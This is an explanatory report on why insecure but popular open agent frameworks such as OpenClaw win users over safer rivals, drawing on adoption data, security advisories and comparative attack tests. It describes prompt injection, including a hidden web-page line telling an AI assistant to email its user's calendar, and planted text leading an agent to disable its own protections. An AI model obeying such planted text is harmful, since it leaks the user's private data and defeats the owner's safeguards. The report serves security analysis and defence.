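# Why insecure but popular open agent frameworks outcompete safer bespoke systems

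## What open agent frameworks are and what they compete with

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, sending email or booking a table. An open agent framework is free software for building or running such agents, with source code that anyone can read. The best known is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat apps. It began in November 2025 as one man's weekend project. By late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). In that time, security researchers published more than a hundred notices of flaws in it.

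Other developers soon released versions that put security first, and any company with a few programmers could write its own agent, but OpenClaw kept growing. Similar things have happened with other software, including the programming language PHP and the publishing system WordPress, though the outcomes differed. Why people pick the less safe product, and how much they risk by it, depends a good deal on what an agent does with the access its owner gives it.

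### How an agent works

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, defines an agent as software that keeps its state from one conversation to the next, plans several steps toward a goal, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without asking for approval every time. A plain chatbot has neither the tools nor the lasting state. A mail rule that forwards invoices acts, but it has no language model to choose the action.

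Suppose a user sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to book a table for four on Friday evening and add the booking to the calendar. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the message first goes to the Gateway, a process that runs all the time on the user's machine and connects the chat apps to everything else. The Gateway checks the sender, and on most channels a stranger gets a pairing code instead of an answer. It then queues the message, because OpenClaw allows only one run at a time in each conversation to keep two runs from scrambling the same history.

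A language model keeps no memory between calls, so OpenClaw next assembles the context, a long text containing its base instructions, any add-on instructions the user has installed, some background files and the conversation so far. The model processes this text and returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. Here it requests Friday's calendar entries. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so ordinary code runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer version. The calendar shows that the user is free from seven, so the model requests the restaurant's web page, then the submission of the booking form, then a new calendar entry. Any result can change the next step. If the restaurant has nothing at seven, the model may try half past eight or ask the user a question.

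When the model replies without making a further request, OpenClaw sends the reply to WhatsApp and saves the transcript so the agent can continue from it next time. Under the default settings, a single run can last up to 48 hours without anyone having to watch.

Permissions sit between the model's request and the code that acts on it. They determine which tools the model has, which commands need a human's approval, and where the commands run. OpenClaw also lets a plugin inspect each tool call and block it before it runs. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a January version of the project's security page, focused on who can talk to the bot, where it may act and what it can touch. The developers wrote that the assistant could read and write files, use network services, send messages and run any shell command, so it could do nearly anything its owner could do from a keyboard. They also told users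 that no setup was perfectly secure.

### Access, and what can go wrong with it

The agent in the example needs the calendar to avoid booking a table for an evening when its owner is abroad, and it needs the browser to book at all. Every permission makes the agent more useful but also increases the harm that a mistake or an attacker could do. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that this was the basic tension in such systems. He thinks OpenClaw's developers can fix individual flaws but cannot easily stop the agent acting on its own, because that is why people want it.

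Li and colleagues describe the dangerous case more precisely, using the existing term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, takes in content from untrusted sources, and can act on the outside world. The restaurant errand meets all three conditions because the calendar is private, a stranger wrote the web page, and the booking form sends information out. The errand is also ordinary, so advice simply to avoid the combination would rule out everyday uses of agents.

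The combination is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The restaurant's page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI assistant to email its user's calendar to some address. The model receives its owner's request and the page as one stretch of text, with no hard barrier between instructions and content. OpenClaw's developers point out in the documentation page *Prompt injection* that the attack works even if only the owner can message the bot. Emails, attachments and search results can all carry it. OpenClaw wraps such content in markers that label it untrusted, but this protects the owner only to the extent that the model follows the label.

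How often the attack succeeds depends on who is attacking. OpenClaw's developers cite a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The organisers counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user, so the rates leave out cruder successes. A low rate per attempt also offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% each would give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attackers do better because they learn from failures. On the same page, the developers cite published success rates above 80% against the best defences once human attackers adapt.

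A second line of defence limits what the model can do if it is fooled. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach on the computer. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes how the agent's commands and file operations can run inside a container, a walled-off space with its own files and, by default, no network connection. If planted text led the model to delete everything in the home folder, the command would reach only the container's files. The Gateway and any tools the user has exempted stay outside the sandbox, and the developers call the arrangement "not a perfect security boundary". According to University of Cambridge guidance, sandboxes for agents contain damage to the host machine and narrow the ways data can leave it. They do little about accounts the agent may legitimately use, so an agent with permission to send its owner's email could still send the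 wrong email.

OpenClaw's default settings do more to restrict who can reach the agent than what it can access. The sandbox is off by default, but other defaults are stricter. OpenClaw's *Security*, as it stood in November 2026, describes them as conservative: on an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and group chats need the owner's approval.

Users widen that reach further with extensions, which are third-party add-ons of any kind. The typical extension is a skill, a folder containing a file of written instructions named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for PDF files. The skill's short header states its name and when to use it, and the body tells the agent to run an accompanying script that extracts the text and tables. The agent loads the full instructions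 only when a task seems to call for them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard in December. Several dozen products now accept it, so a skill written for one agent can often run on another. Writing a skill takes no programming. In a December 2025 demonstration, a single approval gave a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

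Users find and install extensions, called skills, through a registry, which is a public catalogue. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub, where a user who wants help with appointments can search for "calendar" and install a result with one command. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload a skill, and automated checks then scan the skill.

A security advisory is the usual public notice of a flaw in the software itself. It describes one specific flaw and generally gives a severity rating and the version that fixes it. One advisory for OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, covered a flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 that let a hostile website hijack the connection to a user's agent. An advisory can prompt a fix for that kind of flaw within days, but no software update eliminates prompt injection.

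### Popular frameworks, hardened alternatives and bespoke systems

Agent frameworks differ in how much of the loop of model, tools and memory they supply. LangChain, which appeared in October 2022, gives programmers parts for linking model calls to documents and other software, but the programmer still decides what the agent is for, which tools it gets and who may use it. OpenClaw is ready-made, so the user installs it, connects a model and a chat app, and starts giving it instructions. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is a similar personal assistant with an added mechanism for improving itself through use. Li, Shu and colleagues credit OpenClaw with opening autonomous agents to non-technical users for the first time. The difference matters for security because a LangChain developer has at least chosen each of the agent's tools, while a new OpenClaw user may be giving a finished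 program free use of a laptop.

LangChain, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are widely used open-source frameworks for running or building agents. They have two kinds of rival.

A hardened alternative is a public product that does much the same job but is designed primarily around security. NanoClaw is the usual example, and GoClaw's developers advertise it as a port of OpenClaw to another programming language "with enhanced security". There are many such products. In the ASTELD study, Li and colleagues classified more than fifty derivatives of OpenClaw and found their changes concentrated in security, in how tasks run and in where the software runs. But anyone can advertise a product as secure. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the founder of AI.com promoting the site as an easy and secure implementation of OpenClaw. Visitors could only reserve a name there,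 and Willison thought it looked like vaporware.

A bespoke system is an agent that an organisation builds for itself, usually by calling a model's interface directly. An insurer might write one that reads incoming claims, looks up policies and drafts replies for an employee to check. Because the agent has so few tools, a successful prompt injection can do little damage. Attackers also have no public registry to poison or public code to study. But nobody outside the insurer is looking for its mistakes, and a carelessly built bespoke agent with broad powers could be less secure than OpenClaw. The generalisation that bespoke systems are safer therefore needs evidence.

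These categories overlap. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, installs OpenClaw together with a secure runtime, so it both protects the popular framework and helps spread it. Microsoft has built Scout, an agent with corporate security controls, on OpenClaw's technology. A company can also build a bespoke system from LangChain's parts. Buyers who want safety may have to give up something else they want. Among the eight platforms that Li and colleagues compared, none both ran on the user's own machine and offered the level of security large companies expect.

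### OpenClaw's first year

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded the PDF software company PSPDFKit, released the tool that became OpenClaw in the last week of November 2025. It connected a language model to his Mac through WhatsApp and drew modest interest for two months. He had named it Clawd, later Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after a brainstorm with users, and OpenClaw by the end of that week, after a trademark search.

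When OpenClaw announced the last change, it had 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn two million visitors in a single week. The new release included 34 security changes. In the announcement, Steinberger acknowledged that prompt injection remained unsolved across the industry and that the project had grown far beyond what he could maintain alone. Li and colleagues attribute the first surge to easy installation and familiar chat apps, amplified by press and social media, and a second in March to users in China.

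As OpenClaw succeeded, Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, Fortune (2026) reported, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had approached him in person. He chose to join OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and announced the move in mid-February. He wrote that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, which would take much more thought about safety. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation with OpenAI's support.

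By the summer the foundation was an American non-profit with its first full-time staff, and the University of Michigan was its largest donor. The foundation has committed to keeping the code free and open. OpenClaw presents it as a neutral "Switzerland of AI", but it is less independent than that suggests. OpenAI is also a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI that works on improvements OpenAI and OpenClaw share.

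Until July, the project released a new version about every two days, 106 in 230 days. It then released nothing for nearly seven weeks. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes how the next release, on 30 August, began as an effort to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app and grew to involve every part of the software, including security.

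## What adoption figures show about who is winning

Search interest in OpenClaw was already falling when version 2.0 came out. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) cites Google search data for the United States, which peaked in March 2026 and had dropped substantially by the end of August. The project's star count kept rising over the same period. The two figures don't conflict, because searching for a program, bookmarking it, installing it and using it every day are different acts that produce different data. It also matters who the users are, because a hobbyist who wants an assistant on a home computer, a professional programmer and a bank that wants to automate its paperwork choose from different sets of products.

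### GitHub stars

Starring a project on GitHub takes one click. People do it to bookmark the project, show approval or do its author a favour, so a star doesn't mean that anyone has installed the software. Willison noted that OpenClaw had 196,000 stars in mid-February. On 26 August it had about 388,000 stars and some 81,000 forks, which are copies of the code that developers make under their own accounts.

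Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw reached 100,000 GitHub stars in 12 days, compared with about ten years for React, a toolkit for building web pages, and about thirty for the core of the Linux operating system. The Linux figure can't be right, since GitHub opened only in 2008. Li and colleagues also give six months for AutoGPT, an autonomous agent that went viral in 2023. But Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, analyzed 808,042 stars on 15 open agent frameworks and found that AutoGPT gained 111,967 in April 2023 alone. OpenClaw was still faster, but AutoGPT is the nearest precedent, and its growth fell off within a few months. Zhang and colleagues think one reason was that it tended to get stuck in loops that used up its owners' paid credit with the model provider.

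They prefer to count the people who contribute code for every 1,000 stars, on the theory that someone who improves a program probably uses it. LangChain had 41 contributors per 1,000 stars and AutoGPT about nine. OpenClaw was not among the 15 frameworks, but Willison's February figures of 600 contributors and 196,000 stars give it about three. That is low even compared with AutoGPT, although OpenClaw was less than three months old and had had little time to attract contributors. Contributor counts can also mislead. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that some people were copying other people's submissions to build up a record of accepted work.

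GitHub stars can also be bought. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025; FOSS is free and open-source software) cites a price of 8 euro cents for a star that GitHub will probably remove within a month, and 80 cents for one from a more convincing account. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024. The software looked for accounts that starred one project and then went silent, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30 days. It flagged about six million stars.

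Suspect stars never made up more than about 1% of all the stars given in a month, but in July 2024 about one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars showed signs of a campaign to buy stars. Most campaigns promoted short-lived malware, and AI projects were prominent among the rest. The purchased stars drew real attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

Nobody has shown that OpenClaw bought GitHub stars. The suspicion comes from *Why I Replaced OpenClaw*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, whose author built a rival called Wirken. The post notes that OpenClaw gained at least 30,000 stars on 26 January 2026 and treats such a jump as a typical sign of scripted starring, but sudden fame also produces jumps. Zhang and colleagues flagged 16.8% of AutoGPT's stars as anomalous, and 27.7% of those for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. They did not call these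 stars fake, because they could not distinguish a paid campaign from a burst of publicity. If OpenClaw's stars were as doubtful as Langflow's, the worst case they found, about 280,000 would remain, which is 1.5 times AutoGPT's total before any discount, so OpenClaw would still lead in attention after any reasonable correction.

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) tested whether attention of this kind wins users. The researchers took 622 Python packages that were new to the public catalogue in April 2023, picked 100 at random and asked acquaintances to star them. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. The median package gained 20 stars from acquaintances alone and 69 with the purchases added. Over the next five months, the researchers detected no more downloads for the starred packages than for the others. The experiment added only a few dozen stars to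 unknown packages, so it can't rule out an effect from hundreds of thousands. It does make it less likely that stars alone attract users, and more likely that they mostly reflect publicity a project got some other way.

### Downloads

Programmers install software written in JavaScript, including many agents, from a registry called npm, which publishes download counts. A download is closer to use than a star is. *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) uses npm downloads instead of stars for that reason, but notes that the counts also include bots and mirror servers, which keep copies of the registry. A large team can add hundreds of downloads by itself. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) reports that maintainers were already complaining about this kind of inflation, and that a different definition of popularity could produce quite a different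 ranking of the same packages.

Downloads are easier to fake than stars, because starring a project requires an account. Swierzy and colleagues found no sign that npm limits how many downloads it counts from the same address. They also found that people had inflated the number of other packages that depend on a given one. A cryptocurrency scheme had offered to reward projects that many others relied on, and its participants published at least 71,710 junk packages, about 2% of everything on npm. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependants, 532 were part of the scam.

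In their second experiment, Shen and colleagues used a script to raise the median number of downloads for a random set of Python packages from about 20 to about 100. Four months later, they found no detectable gain in real downloads or in activity on the projects' GitHub pages. Downloads, too, are easy to fake, but faking them on this scale brings little benefit.

A more basic difficulty is that agents are not all distributed through the same channels. Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Hermes Agent* lists 16.9 million weekly npm downloads for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and no figure for Hermes Agent, which has no public npm package. An npm ranking would put Hermes at zero, even though it has 236,000 GitHub stars.

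### Tokens, and how Hermes Agent passed OpenClaw

Language models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and model companies charge by the token. Counting tokens measures work done, which stars and downloads cannot. The most cited count comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies and ranks the apps that send them. It ranks only apps that opt in to tracking, and it doesn't count requests sent directly to a model's maker or to models that people run on their own machines.

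Nous Research launched Hermes Agent in February 2026, and OpenClaw led the token-use ranking until May. On 10 May, Hermes processed 224 billion tokens and OpenClaw 186 billion, according to Claw Times' *Hermes Agent overtakes OpenClaw*. Hermes was the first open-source agent to take the top place from OpenClaw. The blogger Captain Jack Smith (2026) recorded the figures again on 26 May in *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* By 24 November, OpenRouter's totals for both agents, which appear to be daily, were several times larger.

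| Date in 2026 | Hermes Agent, tokens | OpenClaw, tokens | Hermes as a multiple of OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | 224 billion | 186 billion | 1.2 |
| 26 May | 629 billion | 154 billion | 4.1 |
| 24 November | 1.75 trillion | 488 billion | 3.6 |

OpenClaw lost the lead to Hermes in May, but its own traffic then roughly tripled in six months. The gap between them opened within about two weeks and has narrowed slightly since. This suggests that Hermes grew more by attracting new users, or new work from existing ones, than by taking traffic from OpenClaw.

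Most explanations for the interest in Hermes concern its features. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* emphasizes that Hermes writes its own skills. When it has worked on a problem for a long time and judges that it has succeeded, it saves the method for reuse. It also keeps notes on its user's preferences and on lessons from earlier work. Interest picked up in late April and May, as several new releases made the program easier to use. Claw Times adds that weeks of press coverage had presented Hermes as the more stable choice. Nobody has tested these explanations, and the evidence for them is mainly that the timing fits.

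Security played only a minor part, in that OpenClaw's security problems at launch helped set off the wave of similar agents that includes Hermes. Nothing in these accounts suggests that users moved to Hermes for safety. Hermes also had far fewer skills than OpenClaw, so a large catalogue of extensions did not protect OpenClaw's lead. This may be partly because Hermes reads the same SKILL.md format, so users give up less by switching.

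It is harder to tell how many people account for these tokens. Some users complain that Hermes needs more tokens than OpenClaw for the same work, and a background process in Hermes calls a model to review and merge the skills it has written. Captain Jack Smith points out that a single request to an agent can turn into a long chain of browsing, checking and correcting, so a large total may come from a few users who delegate long jobs.

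One team can distort a ranking by tokens. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator says he spent $10M in tokens last month* (2026) summarises an October report in The Register. At an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, $10 million would buy 10 trillion tokens, about two-thirds of OpenClaw's monthly usage on OpenRouter at its November rate. The real price could be well above or below a dollar, and there is no indication that Steinberger's spending went through OpenRouter. Still, such a ranking is a poor guide to the number of users, because one person's usage could rival that of a whole user base.

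Among hobbyists who run their own assistants, the popular open frameworks are still clearly ahead. Hermes and OpenClaw led OpenRouter's November list for this type of app, followed by a service with 79.5 billion tokens in third place and one with 27.7 billion in fifth. The hardened alternative NanoClaw was not in the top five. If it opts in to the list and belongs to that category, it handled less than 6% of OpenClaw's traffic. Otherwise the list doesn't measure its use, which could be larger. Franzen names NanoClaw among the newer rivals that OpenClaw's security and isolation problems helped inspire, and asks whether version 2.0 has removed the reason to switch. So popularity does beat safety among hobbyists, though the most popular product changed within six months of the first craze.

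### What professional developers use

Different tools lead at work. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. Between May and July 2026, 39% of them used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% OpenAI's Codex and 12% Cursor. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with no large company behind it, reached 7%, although 42% of developers had heard of it. JetBrains sells its own AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the results, but it put their use at only about 9%.

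Most of these developers have chosen a finished commercial product, which is neither a popular open framework nor a bespoke system. OpenClaw and Hermes don't appear in the results. The survey covered coding tools used at work, so a programmer who uses OpenClaw to sort personal email would not be counted as an OpenClaw user.

The same survey shows how much OpenRouter misses. In OpenRouter's November figures, Hermes used 1.75 trillion tokens in one day, nearly level with Claude Code's 1.86 trillion, and led by 52.9 trillion to 46.6 trillion over what seems to be a month. But Claude Code's users usually pay Anthropic directly, from $20 a month, and their requests never pass through OpenRouter. Hermes works with almost any model, so it is the sort of program people open an OpenRouter account to use.

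Leads don't last long in this market either. Copilot fell from 29% to 21% in a year, while Claude Code more than doubled its share in about six months and Codex rose from 3% to 16%. The market was also growing fast. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents said in April that they used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. JetBrains reports a higher figure, 68% of professional developers using coding agents daily, partly because Stack Overflow's respondents included students and academic researchers, who use agents less.

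Developers also use open toolkits to build their own agents. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) surveyed 554 engineers, mostly in the United States, in April and May. When asked which frameworks they used to build agents, they most often chose OpenAI's open-source Agents SDK, which was picked by 51% of those at companies they rated as successful with agents and 30% of the rest. In a question about AI tools in general, 7% of the first group and 2% of the second picked LangChain and LangGraph, its companion for more complex agents. Yet in March the Agents SDK had 19,699 stars on GitHub and LangChain had about 130,000, so ranking the two by stars gives the wrong order. Temporal sells software for running agents and recruited only people who already used them, so the percentages are not market shares, but the contrast is too large for that to explain.

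Professional developers code with commercial agents and build with whatever toolkit suits them, often one from a model company. Unsafe open frameworks have mostly not displaced their rivals among these developers.

### What companies put into production

The most detailed evidence on company systems comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with pilots, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 responses that described a system in production or pilot use.

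The two halves of the study found different rates of framework use. Of the 20 teams, 17 had written their own code and called a model directly, and only three used an outside framework. In the survey, 61% used one, with LangChain and LangGraph the most common at 25%. Chance can't account for the difference. Even if the 20 teams had been a random sample, a count of three would be unlikely if the true share were above about 38%.

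The more likely reason is that the researchers asked different groups of people. They began the interviews with teams in their professional network at large technology companies, where engineers can easily write an agent from scratch. They spread the survey through agent-building events, an online course and social media, which probably reached more people who were starting out. Some teams also change their approach as they grow, and two had moved from a framework such as CrewAI to their own code when they went into production. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as fixed rates for the whole industry.

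Teams gave three reasons for writing their own code. The first was flexibility, because a production agent has to fit a company's private systems and data, and frameworks were too rigid for that. One team needed a different arrangement for each client. This fits with Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, which reports integration with existing systems as the most common challenge, at 46%. The second was simplicity, because the core loop of model and tool calls in an agent is short, and a team that writes it avoids relying on a lot of other people's code. The third was security, because company policies ban certain outside libraries and teams have to write compliant replacements.

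Only the last of these has to do with safety, and even there the teams were following a rule more than comparing risks. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality and correctness ahead of security. Much of their security was a by-product of restricting the agent, for example by letting it read data but not change it. Sixteen of the 20 used a workflow with steps set in advance, and 68% of the surveyed agents ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. These systems are very different from an assistant that may run on its own for up to 48 hours. They also weren't competing with OpenClaw, whose first version appeared weeks after the survey closed in October 2025. The study compares custom code with toolkits like LangChain, so it can't show that companies considered OpenClaw and rejected it.

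Newer data suggest that toolkits are gaining. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on the software that companies run, which is better evidence than what their employees remember. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, looked for 35 agent frameworks in its customers' systems. The share of organisations using at least one rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the beginning of 2026, with a similar pattern in small and large companies. OpenClaw was not among the 35. More than four in five organisations still used none of them, but some of those will have had no agents, so the figure doesn't show how many build their own. Datadog's customers are also more likely than companies in general to use cloud services.

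Building in-house is also getting easier. In Temporal's survey, 92% of engineers said their team had tried to build software that it would once have bought, and about a quarter said they had succeeded and it had made a big difference. If AI tools make custom code easier to write, the argument from simplicity gets stronger. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 57% of more than 1,300 respondents said they had agents in production, with large enterprises ahead, but people who answer a survey from a maker of agent tools are more likely than most to have built an agent.

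Company production systems therefore have no clear winner. Experienced teams tend to write their own code, a growing minority of organisations use open toolkits, and personal assistants like OpenClaw barely appear in the figures. OpenClaw 2.0 is an attempt to change that, with shared sessions and role-based permissions. Companies gave their own agents little autonomy in 2025, but that may also be changing. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) found that among teams using agents, 89% now let them write data as well as read it, up from 52% a year earlier, though most still require a human in the loop.

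## How insecure the popular frameworks are, and whether rivals are safer

An agent that can write data as well as read it can do more damage when it fails. Agents fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. The design may give the agent more access than its job needs, or the code may contain a mistake. An owner may install sound software unsafely, or an outsider may manipulate the model through text that it reads. Published lists of flaws mostly record mistakes in code, so they are a poor guide to the other three problems.

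### Design, code, deployment and manipulation

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a design problem. The team, from IBM Research, studied OpenClaw's code as it stood in February. The agent can do almost anything its owner can, including change its own program files and settings, so planted text could lead it to switch off its own protections. Eykholt and colleagues don't regard this as a bug that a patch could remove, because the program is meant to act as the user.

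One coding flaw affected OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service that gives each user a permanent ID and a display name the user can change at will. An owner who wanted only Alice to command the agent would put "alice" on a list of approved senders. OpenClaw compared the list with both the ID and the display name, so a stranger could command the agent by changing their display name to "alice". The developers fixed the flaw by deleting the comparison with display names. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), they had originally accepted names as a convenience. For a similar flaw in the Telegram connection, the project had an automated test confirming that the unsafe behaviour worked. Thirteen advisories describe versions of this mistake, which recurred because each chat app's connection had its own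 code and there was no shared identity check.

An owner can make a deployment insecure even when the software has no bug, for example by opening the Gateway to the public internet without a password to reach it remotely. An owner can also make subtler mistakes with OpenClaw's permission rules, which apply at several levels, from the whole installation down to a single tool. Eykholt and colleagues found it hard to work out which rule takes precedence. An automated audit can't catch a rule that is valid but isn't what the owner meant.

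The restaurant page with hidden instructions is the standard case of manipulation. A less obvious one involved Slack, another workplace chat service. OpenClaw copied details of the Slack channel into the agent's base instructions, so anyone who could edit those details could give the model instructions with the owner's authority. This was also a coding flaw because the developers could fix it, whereas they have no such fix for the restaurant page.

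### What the advisories record

Suwansathit and colleagues collected the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. They classified each by the part of the program containing the flaw and, for a selection, compared the code before and after the fix. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories by mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of that month, while the maintainers were still fixing the first batch, and the remaining 247 came in March and April as more researchers joined.

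| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Running of tools, such as file access and the browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Every other part of the program depends on it, so an attacker who controls the Gateway can reach all of them. Individual ratings can understate the danger of flaws used together. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, none rated critical, that together gave an attacker control of the owner's computer.

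Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, even though prompt injection is probably the most discussed danger of agents. The low count doesn't mean that prompt injection is rare, because advisories cover flaws that someone can fix, and most prompt injection has no fix. The count also excludes most malicious skills, because the fault lies in the skill, not in OpenClaw.

One fix to OpenClaw's sandbox added 691 lines of code and removed six. Until then, OpenClaw had passed sandbox settings to Docker, the container software, without checking them, so the isolation held only as long as nobody chose a dangerous setting. Suwansathit and colleagues think similar flaws kept reappearing because of this pattern, in which each part of the program applies its own rules about whom to trust.

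Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, extended the period to 15 May and fetched 602 advisories. If the two teams counted the same way, the pace had slowed to a little over four a day. To get the faulty code, they looked up the change that fixed each flaw and downloaded the version just before it. They couldn't find the fix for 130 advisories, and another 26 involved no code that their tools could scan. OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had graded 12 of the remaining 446 as critical, 134 as high, 250 as medium and 50 as low, so about a third were critical or high. The most common type, with 77 advisories, was a permission check that an attacker could bypass.

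The same researchers also tested whether ordinary security scanners would have caught these flaws. On 217 advisories held back for testing, one leading scanner flagged 21.7% and another 13.8%. Rules written for agents raised those rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. But when they ran the improved scanners on OpenClaw's code from June and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real. So flaws remained in June, and finding them took human judgement. The number of advisories a project receives therefore depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws.

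*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had 629 GitHub-reviewed advisories by 23 September, the most of any project. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, came second with 421. GitHub reviews advisories in a separate step that can lag behind publication, so OpenClaw may have gained more than 27 advisories after the middle of May. Socket, which sells security tools, points out that an unreviewed advisory doesn't trigger GitHub's automatic alerts, so people whose software depends on a flawed package may never hear of the flaw.

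Other counts are far lower. Li and colleagues, using public trackers, put OpenClaw at just over 100 advisories in April, when Suwansathit and colleagues put it at 470. Li and colleagues also found just over ten entries for it in the international CVE catalogue. A flaw can have a GitHub advisory without a CVE number. Counts for two frameworks are comparable only if they come from the same list and cover the same months.

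### Installations that anyone can reach

Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations are open to the internet differ even more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, cites early scans that found just over 900 Gateways with no password or other login. *Poster: ClawdGo* (2026), a short paper on training agents to recognise attacks, cites the security company Bitdefender's figure of 135,000 exposed agents. Li and colleagues report more than 500,000.

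The scans' figures differ partly because OpenClaw's user base was multiplying that winter, but more because the scans count different things. The largest figure includes Gateways that are reachable from the internet but require a password, while the smallest excludes them. Li and colleagues separate these cases. Of at least 500,000 reachable installations, they report that over 30,000 had material security risks and that attackers could directly exploit over 15,000, or about 3%. That share is much less alarming than the headline figure, but on each of those 15,000 machines an outsider might still take over an agent that can read files and send email.

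The Gateway now accepts only local connections by default, so when one is reachable from outside, someone has usually changed a setting or put the software on a rented server.

Keeping a Gateway off the internet doesn't make it safe either. For example, a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, let a hostile website hijack a user's connection. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that OpenClaw took a Gateway's address from a web link and connected to it without asking. Because the connection started on the owner's side, a scan of the internet would have missed many of the people at risk. The developers fixed the flaw at the end of January, but owners who didn't update remained vulnerable.

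### The same attacks on several products

Researchers have to run the same attacks on each product to find out whether a buyer would be safer with another one, because counts of flaws and installations don't measure how products compare.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tried 16 attacks on four open agents in May. They chose the most-starred project in each of four groups: OpenClaw, a full-featured assistant; IronClaw, which is designed for security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a protective container. The attacks included reading another user's conversation, changing the agent's settings and tampering with its logs. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The researchers kept the recommended default settings where they could,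 because most people do.

| Agent | GitHub stars, May 2026 | Attacks that worked | Attacks blocked | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 366,200 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 19,900 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Nanobot | 41,300 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 12,100 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

OpenClaw did worst by a wide margin, but all four products let an attacker read other users' data and send messages to people the agent should not have contacted. IronClaw did well partly because it lacks the features that four of the attacks targeted. Nanobot, which doesn't market itself mainly on security, did as well as IronClaw, although the researchers had turned on a sandbox that is off by default. Four products are too few to show that more popular products tend to be less secure, and Nanobot had more stars than either of the two security products and blocked more attacks than both.

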